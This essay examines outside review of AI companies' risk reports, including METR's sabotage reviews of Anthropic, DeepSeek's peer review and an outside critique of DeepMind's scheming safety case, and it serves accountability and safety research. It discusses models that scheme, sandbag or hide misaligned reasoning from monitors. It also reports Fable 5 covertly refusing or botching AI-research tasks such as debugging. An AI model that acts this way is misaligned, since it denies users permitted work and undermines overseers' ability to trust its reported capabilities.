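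The field is so small that barring every reviewer with ties to the company would disqualify many of the people able to do the work. A more practical rule is to ask each reviewer about shares, past jobs, job applications and close relationships, keep anyone with a personal tie to the people who wrote the report off the team, and publish any remaining ties. A second reviewer from a different professional circle would also help. Anthropic now uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so readers of its findings should ask how it separates the two businesses.

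### Agreeing the terms

Before the company hands over anything confidential, both sides should agree on what the reviewer will see, how long the review will take, and who can change or block the published text.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what good access can include. The report under review argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR:

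- the full report, and the version with its planned redactions
- a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- sample data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card
- the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its thresholds for autonomy

METR also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. This permission is easy to overlook when drafting a contract, but outside testers often sign their own confidentiality agreements and may be unable to discuss the same model with each other without a waiver.

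The reviewer will need to explain how it protects the company's secrets. METR gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is (*How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026). For each evaluation, METR also makes a private copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. If the reviewer will also run the model, the contract needs security rules too. After its models attacked outside systems from third-party test environments, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

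The Summer 2025 review officially began on 20 August, and METR published it about ten weeks later, on 28 October, when Opus 4 had been on sale for five months. METR's next sabotage review, of Claude Opus 4.6, took only a month but also came after release. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

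That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it before a release. A company that wants a review to inform its release decision should probably start the review while still training the model. The reviewer could begin with the parts of the argument that don't depend on the final version, such as security and monitoring, and review the test results last.

METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic read METR's Summer 2025 review before publication. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, not try to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR considered the arrangement reasonable given what it had seen. But an informal understanding is least reliable when the company dislikes a conclusion, which is when the reviewer most needs it. It would be better to write down which kinds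 of information the company may cut, how many days it has, and that the reviewer may tell readers about any cuts.

### Reading the report

A reviewer should first work out which claims the conclusion depends on. The Summer 2025 report considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Each of these three general claims, if true, made all nine less likely. An error in one of them would weaken the argument about several kinds of sabotage, so a reviewer with little time should start there.

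METR complained that the report didn't make clear which evidence mattered most, or which results would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks companies for much the same information.

It also helps to compare the report with the company's other documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, looked at a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The system card added that three of the 16 had originally considered this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after somebody followed up with them.

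The respondents may have had good reasons to change their minds, since people do misread survey questions. But METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressured them, and Anthropic had based its judgement about the model's research ability mainly on this survey. Anyone with both public documents could have found the discrepancy.

### The assurance checklist

Even an unredacted report contains only what the company thought to include. METR therefore sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of ten assumptions for the company to confirm or deny, each with a short explanation. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under test, that the model had never shown signs of deliberately underperforming in tests during training, that METR's access was good enough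 to get roughly the model's best performance, and that researchers knew of nothing else essential to the assessment.

The checklist makes it harder to omit something by accident, because a person has to consider each assumption and commit to an answer. It also makes deliberate omissions riskier, because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but would have to lie to deny it in writing. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

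The idea would also work for other risks. For a virology trial, a reviewer might ask the company to confirm that it ran no earlier trial with a worse result, that graders didn't know which protocols came from people using the model, and that no individual protocol was much more dangerous than the average.

METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed. So readers can see that METR asked the right sort of question, but they have to trust its account of the answers.

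### The answer that changed

One of the assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*. Companies read this reasoning to find out why a model did something, but it is less useful if training has interfered with it. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them.

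In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic investigated further, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later published information about how it had handled the problem in several models.

Whoever filled in the form probably gave an honest answer to a question that nobody had looked into closely, and nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone lied. A reviewer who asks only for confirmations will get a lot of answers like that. For the assumptions that matter most, the reviewer should also ask how the company knows and who checked.

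The correction also affected the review. METR thought that Opus 4 might be able to keep simple misaligned reasoning out of its written thoughts, especially if training had discouraged it from expressing such reasoning. This was one of METR's main disagreements with the report, though it still considered the overall risk low because the model's abilities were limited.

After reading the report and the checklist answers, METR asked about four other subjects: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. It also shared estimates of the growth in computing power, but METR could not directly verify them.

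### Interviewing staff

METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic used its internal messaging system to ask for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could then contact the volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews.

By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's answers.

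A single interview is very weak evidence. If one in five relevant employees knew something that contradicted the company's answers, a randomly chosen interviewee would have an 80% chance of not knowing it. With ten interviews, the chance that none of the ten knew would fall to about 11%. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since an employee with a serious complaint might be especially unlikely to answer a request on the company's own messaging system. METR could also approach other people privately, which helped.

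METR did better in later work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews during an eleven-week stay at Anthropic. A reviewer could ask for a minimum number of interviews in the contract and choose interviewees from a staff list instead of waiting for volunteers.

### Grading each claim

METR judged each of the report's major claims on three criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether the company presented its evidence clearly, without gaps it could easily have filled. *Analytical rigor* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company's confidence matched the evidence. The third is whether METR agreed with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. Judging these separately allows a reviewer to say that a claim is probably true but poorly argued.

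METR also sorted its individual objections by severity:

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion |
| Significant | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but doesn't affect the key conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

METR found no critical issues in either of its two sabotage reviews. In the first, it rated a claim with a significant issue "non-critical", which a hurried reader could mistake for praise. By the second, it had renamed this rating "significant issue(s)".

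The grades show changes between the two reviews that the overall conclusions don't. METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was very low. But in Summer 2025 it fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two. For Opus 4.6 it fully agreed with nine of 15 and mostly agreed with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

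These grades are still matters of opinion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) against talking of "auditing" AI companies as though the methods existed. She notes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Accountants can apply rules that other accountants accept, but METR had to invent its own categories, and another competent reviewer might have called some of its significant issues minor or critical.

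### Exchanging drafts

An earlier version of the Summer 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of these were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 issues were gone by the time METR finished.

This can happen because the company supplies missing evidence, corrects its reasoning, or just deletes a sentence the reviewer disliked. The first two improve the report, but a deletion only makes it look better and may leave the company's thinking unchanged. The totals alone don't show which happened, and METR published only the final version of that review. METR received the last draft of Anthropic's report on 26 October, two days before publication, so it can't have had much time to check late changes.

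METR handled this better with Opus 4.6. It received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version, with a list of the issues it had removed: two significant, six minor, and one already settled privately with Anthropic. METR (2026) recommended reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. In May, METR again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

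Publishing both the company's original draft and the version revised with an expert's help takes little extra work and lets readers see how good the company's argument was on its own. Most of a company's internal safety decisions will never get an outside review, so the original draft is a better guide to their quality.

A company's private answers are another problem, because readers can't check them. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and dropped or downgraded several objections because of the replies. In one case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. The company told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor, but readers of the February risk report couldn't see this information. METR did mark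 every issue it settled this way.

A company's private answers can also make a reviewer more suspicious of its report. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments in the report had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at the task tested than the published results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but also slightly more concerned that the report's other experiments contained undetected errors.

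### Publishing, and how the terms have changed

A published review should state what the reviewers saw, how long they had, who could change the text, and whether anyone did. METR now puts most of this at the top of its reviews. The terms of its reviews have changed several times in little more than a year, and not always for the better.

For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication or redact text, but it used neither power to change a major conclusion. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about differences in scale and training between two models, and told readers it had. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was doing a review. This made the veto much less dangerous, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

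METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with the full chain of thought, and a wide range of confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report about all four after the companies had approved which confidential information it could disclose.

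The exercise reviewed companies at a particular time instead of reviewing individual releases, so it could include models that the public might never get. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft as a courtesy a week before publication. METR made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. This right can act much like a veto, because if a company withdraws after seeing an unfavourable private report, the public never learns that the report existed. METR could mostly solve this problem by announcing the participants at the start. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

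In October 2026 METR returned to terms closer to its earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions. During the publication review, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology after feedback from Anthropic, but did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and expected to do later work under different terms.

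Anthropic had announced those terms five days earlier, when it said it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

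The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of the categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

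| METR's work | What METR could use | Company's power to block publication | Company's power to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 review | Full report, internal documents, checklist, one interview | Not explicit; Anthropic read the review first | Confidential information, by informal understanding |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Full report, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto | Yes, and METR could say so |
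| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | No veto, but companies could leave silently | Yes; METR noted only highly relevant cuts |
| Risk Report review, October 2026 | Internal report only | Veto | Yes |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Offices, internal tools, staff | None | Yes, within categories fixed in advance |

Embedding reviewers in the company solves some of the earlier problems. They can learn about a failed experiment over lunch, and they depend less on the company to choose which documents to send. They can also watch staff make decisions instead of reading about them afterwards in a report. But people who share an office for months tend to become friends, and METR already has more social ties to Anthropic than some critics like. Rotating the reviewers every few months would help, though each new one would need time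 to learn how the company works.

Giving reviewers access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, has acknowledged that this makes the work hard for others to verify.

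According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need suitable expertise and consistent methods, or nobody can compare their results. She added that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An embedded team is well placed to examine the whole system, but this is expensive.

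### When a company has to get a review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the Summer 2025 report as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. The version of the policy adopted in February 2026 requires external review in certain circumstances, by reviewers who have no major conflicts of interest and who see the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic held at the time that its models did not yet require such a review, so the reviews it arranged that spring were voluntary.

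A rule requiring independent review is only as strong as the procedure for deciding when it applies. If the managers who want to release a model also decide whether it needs a review, they have an obvious reason to say it doesn't. The company's board or a regulator should be able to request a review without the managers' agreement.

Outside pressure may soon matter more than the policy. Anthropic presented its embedded evaluators partly as a way to meet its pledge to have an external auditor under the White House accord. The accord doesn't require auditors to follow a procedure like METR's, so a company could hire a firm that reads a summary without interviewing anyone.

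### OpenAI, and companies that test each other

OpenAI has worked with METR mainly on new tests. METR lists 12 evaluations in partnership with AI developers since March 2023, and nine include an OpenAI model. Testing and reviewing overlap, because the assurance checklist comes from one of these evaluations. A tester who suspects the company has better prompts or tools needs the same written assurances as someone reading a report.

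OpenAI has also asked METR to review its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss, a pair of open models released in August 2025. Users can retrain such models and remove their safeguards, so OpenAI trained a version for misuse to test this. METR reviewed the methodology and published a summary that October. This sort of review can be very useful if it happens early enough for the company to change the experiment, since a reviewer who finds a flaw in a finished report can only lower its grade.

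In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests for misaligned behaviour on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published their findings in August. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were more willing than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI reported that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure.

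Competitors have expertise that a small non-profit might lack, and can spot weaknesses that the developer's own tests were not designed to find. When competitors review each other, they have a commercial reason to make each other look bad, but they also have a reason to hold back, since each knows the other is about to publish too. Competitors are unsuitable for reviewing confidential reports, because companies make many of their redactions to keep information from rivals.

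### Dependence on goodwill

Nearly all of this work has happened because a company agreed to it. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that its early evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI were informal pilots, and that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments of access. It has much better access now, but it still has no independent right to be at Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic while the company can revoke its authority at any time.

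METR has been frank about how this affects its work. In its report on four companies, it said that it relies on strong working relationships with them and had offered the silent exit for that reason. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

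Leaving out a claim that can't be solidly defended is good practice. Readers lose more from the other concessions. A customer choosing between two suppliers, or an official with time to investigate only one company, would particularly want a comparison, and METR was unusually well placed to make one.

METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. It considered the lack of an approval right a real improvement on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also said that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR's record gives some support to its confidence in its conclusions. It has told readers that it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's central claims, and in another review it found that a report did not adequately support its own conclusion.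 Anthropic responded by giving METR more access.

But Anthropic has volunteered for more scrutiny than any other company, and it may tolerate criticism better than others would. Nobody knows how METR would fare with a company that cared less about its reputation for safety, because such a company is unlikely to invite a review.

A company could end some of this dependence without a new law. It could sign a contract for a fixed period, such as two years, that it cannot cancel because of an unfavourable finding, and announce the contract on the day it starts. If the company broke the contract, it would have to do so publicly. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have a stronger position because they work for a government and the bank can't ask them to leave. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators,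 including their funding, access and independence.

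## Review by academics and scientific journals

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it. A company that submits a paper to a scientific journal has less control over the review. An editor who doesn't work for the company chooses several experts, called referees, who criticise the paper in writing, usually anonymously. The authors answer each comment and revise the paper, sometimes over several rounds, and the editor decides whether to publish it. Machine-learning conferences follow a similar process with fixed deadlines. They usually give authors one chance to reply and decide within a few months.

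A company can withdraw a paper if it dislikes the comments, but it can't dismiss a hostile referee or veto the verdict. Journals expect authors to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also attach corrections and retractions to the paper, whereas a company can replace a system card at any time. Nature (2025) publishes the referees' reports and the authors' replies with every research paper submitted since 16 June 2025, so readers can see what the authors changed and why.

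Referees normally judge only what the authors send them. They don't rerun the tests, read the transcripts, interview staff or inspect the company's private data. A referee for Anthropic's virology trial could ask why one group had four days and the others three, but wouldn't regrade the protocols. Even for ordinary science, *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) calls the usefulness and sustainability of peer review contentious.

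### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a paper on R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had submitted the paper on 14 February, and eight referees commented over several rounds (SCMP's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025)).

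In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added technical details, including some about its safety and the kinds of data it was trained on. SCMP reports that the article disclosed details of the models' risks for the first time and noted that open models are particularly easy to jailbreak.

The change of language matters for safety. R1 writes out a "thought process" before it answers, and DeepSeek took the growing use of words like "wait" during training as a sign of self-reflection. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, doubts this. He points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training rewarded everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends, so the text may not show how the model got there. Companies that read their models' reasoning for signs of bad intentions have the same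 problem.

The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of AI-generated text. DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so the referees couldn't check. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying.

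That is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek didn't. The evidence also came from other laboratories, which could try the method because DeepSeek had published so much of it. A paper about a closed model would probably not get this kind of check.

DeepSeek's paper in Nature still had large gaps after seven months of review. An AI governance researcher complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text covers the training data in one sentence, and that the 83 pages of supplementary material give counts for the maths problems and code but not their sources. The researcher found the safety tests thorough but static, meaning that the testers didn't adapt their attacks as a real attacker would. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data. Nature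 could have made fuller disclosure a condition of publication, but DeepSeek might then have withdrawn the paper.

The review also came much too late to affect the release. By the time the paper appeared, R1 had 10.9 million downloads. The same delay would matter even more in 2026. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), and it had moved on to Mythos 5.1 by September. A paper on Fable 5 submitted on the day of the model's release would appear around 10 January 2027 if review took as long as it did for R1.

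Journal review is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. It is better suited to assessing methods, such as the design of an uplift trial, that companies will reuse on later models.

### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

Academics can also review what a company has already published, without waiting for it to submit a paper. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

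DeepMind argues from two main premises that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as shown by its performance on test tasks. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but if a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, its failure on the stealth tests would no longer be reassuring.

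The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's (University of London) and the non-profit SaferAI. Each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they had only public documents. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't all focus on the same ones. Then they checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, arguments that DeepMind's conclusion was unjustified. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

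The reviewers' most interesting objection is to DeepMind's assumption that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

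These examples are weaker than they look. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, so Knight Capital's loss doesn't qualify. The CrowdStrike outage does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were also accidents, and a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to avoid suspicion. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that one bad change can cause severe harm if it gets past ordinary checks, and getting one past them may take much less than exceptional stealth.

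Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

Other objections concern what DeepMind left undefined. It didn't specify how much harm counts as severe, or whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it purely as research. The reviewers applied the standards for a release decision, which is harsh if the case was only research.

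Some of their criticisms are that the case breaks the rules of a framework for safety arguments that one of the critics, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. For someone deciding whether to trust Gemini, I expect these criticisms to matter less than the missing evidence about oversight.

The reviewers recommend that companies state which decision a safety case supports, how long it stays valid, and which part they consider weakest. The time limit matters because the case relies partly on the absence of abilities that developers want their products to have, such as situational awareness. If a company has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument. Reviewers should work out the risks themselves before they read the company's analysis.

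Using only public documents, the reviewers found undefined terms, unsupported premises and a questionable theory of how harm happens. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had done the missing risk analysis and left it out, or had never done it. They also couldn't have learned of something like the failed scans that Anthropic told METR about privately. They spent time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for that material.

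DeepMind made this review possible by publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests. Barrett and colleagues worry that criticism could discourage companies from doing this again. A company that publishes two vague paragraphs gives reviewers much less to criticise, so a long list of objections is not a sign that a company is worse than its competitors.

### Barriers to independent testing

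Researchers who want to test a closed model themselves need an account, which the company can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what researchers do to find flaws, such as getting past safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Researchers also risked lawsuits under American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing technical protections.

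Part of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, a sample they admit is skewed. The sample leaves out people who were too worried to start the research. Those who do go ahead may choose milder attacks to stay out of trouble, in which case the published research will underestimate what a real attacker could do.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually include keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, such as 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would either let universities and non-profits approve researchers or offer a transparent appeals process. Longpre and colleagues argued that the company should not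 be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. According to FAS, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024. OpenAI extended its own protections to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal.

An obvious objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Under the proposal, anyone who broke the rules would lose protection once a court reviewed what they had done. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because an attacker may already have what he wanted by the time anyone investigates. The most dangerous tests therefore seem to need approval in advance.

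Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a later proposal, from a larger group, for a standard report form, safe harbours, and a shared centre to coordinate disclosure among developers. The centre would help because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute writes that many researchers currently report a flaw to nobody, or to only one of the companies it affects.

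HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside red-teamers and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. This request is reasonable for a flaw the company can fix, but a researcher who finds a mistake in a safety report has less reason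 to wait.

A company can also ruin a test without banning anyone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research when it released Fable 5. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model refused tasks such as debugging AI code, or did them badly. Within about two days, Anthropic agreed to tell users when the limits applied, but kept the limits. Under the original policy, an academic measuring these abilities could have published a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

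From 12 June, the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off researchers along with all other customers. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic believed that research on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had led to the controls. The government lifted them on 30 June (Willison, 2026). If Anthropic was right, every other researcher lost access for more than two weeks because of one research finding. No company's safe harbour can prevent that, and the next person to find a bypass may hesitate to publish it.

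The newest access programmes, like Anthropic's for METR, are open to a few chosen evaluators. OpenAI's head promised the same kind of access in September 2026 (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026), but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Academics outside these programmes may not always need such deep access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false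 response. The models in both experiments were tiny, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. The results suggest that a researcher refused internal access could sometimes negotiate for more free queries instead, though not when the concern is that the company is cheating.

Free queries also create a tie, because researchers who will need more have a reason to be polite to the company that grants them. Longpre and colleagues also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Journal referees have ties too. Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper, works for Hugging Face, where R1 was the most popular model at the time. That tie doesn't make his review unsound, but readers can take it into account only because they know he was a referee. Journals could publish referees' financial ties even when they keep the names secret.

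### Faster review

The main argument for faster review is that a careful verdict on a model is of limited use once its successor is on sale. Much of the delay also seems avoidable. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case worked one day a week for three months, or about 13 working days, so they could perhaps have finished in under three weeks if someone had paid them to work full time. They would still have had to wait for DeepMind to reply, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker cycle is possible.

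The medical journal NEJM AI has described a "Human+AI" process as part of accelerated review, according to *Can AI help with peer review in transplantation research?* The paper suggests that models could flag omissions and inconsistencies while people concentrate on judgement. This division of work would suit safety reports. A model could plausibly have flagged that Anthropic's system card and risk report gave different accounts of the same staff survey, and it could check a report against STREAM in minutes.

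Editors may trust AI review tools too much. Giorgio Gilestro warns in Academica's *AI-powered reviewing tools like LLMs must first be reviewed themselves* that untested tools could destroy the credibility of review. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) adds that automated signals change what authors do, and asks developers to state how those signals relate to scientific quality. A company could run its safety report through the editor's tool until it got a good result, without improving any of its tests. Many of the best tools also come from the companies under review. An editor could avoid some of these problems by running an open model on the journal's own computers, which would also keep an unpublished report away from competitors.

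Journals could also take their time reviewing a test's method, then review the results quickly. Under a format called *registered reports*, some journals already accept studies based on their design, before anyone has collected data. A journal could review the design of a virology trial this way, including the threshold for concern, so that the company could not adjust the threshold after seeing the score. For each new model, referees would then only have to check that the company had followed the design and reported everything, which might take days.

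Readers might mistake a quick check for a full review, so the published verdict could cover only whether the company followed the design, leaving a longer review to assess whether the model is safe. Referees might also keep approving a design after it no longer suits newer models, so approval could expire after a year.

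## Deciding what to withhold from the public version

Academics can criticise only what they can read, so a company that decides what to cut from a safety report also influences which criticisms it will face. Some cuts are clearly right, such as removing the graded protocols from a virology trial, which hardly anyone outside a few government and biosecurity teams needs. But a company can also cite "security" or "commercial sensitivity" to hide a result that is merely embarrassing, and readers need some way to tell whether a cut is justified.

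### Five reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Who can properly see the full version | What the company can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The details would help an attacker | Government testers, and reviewers with the right expertise and good security | Scores, human baselines, how the test worked |
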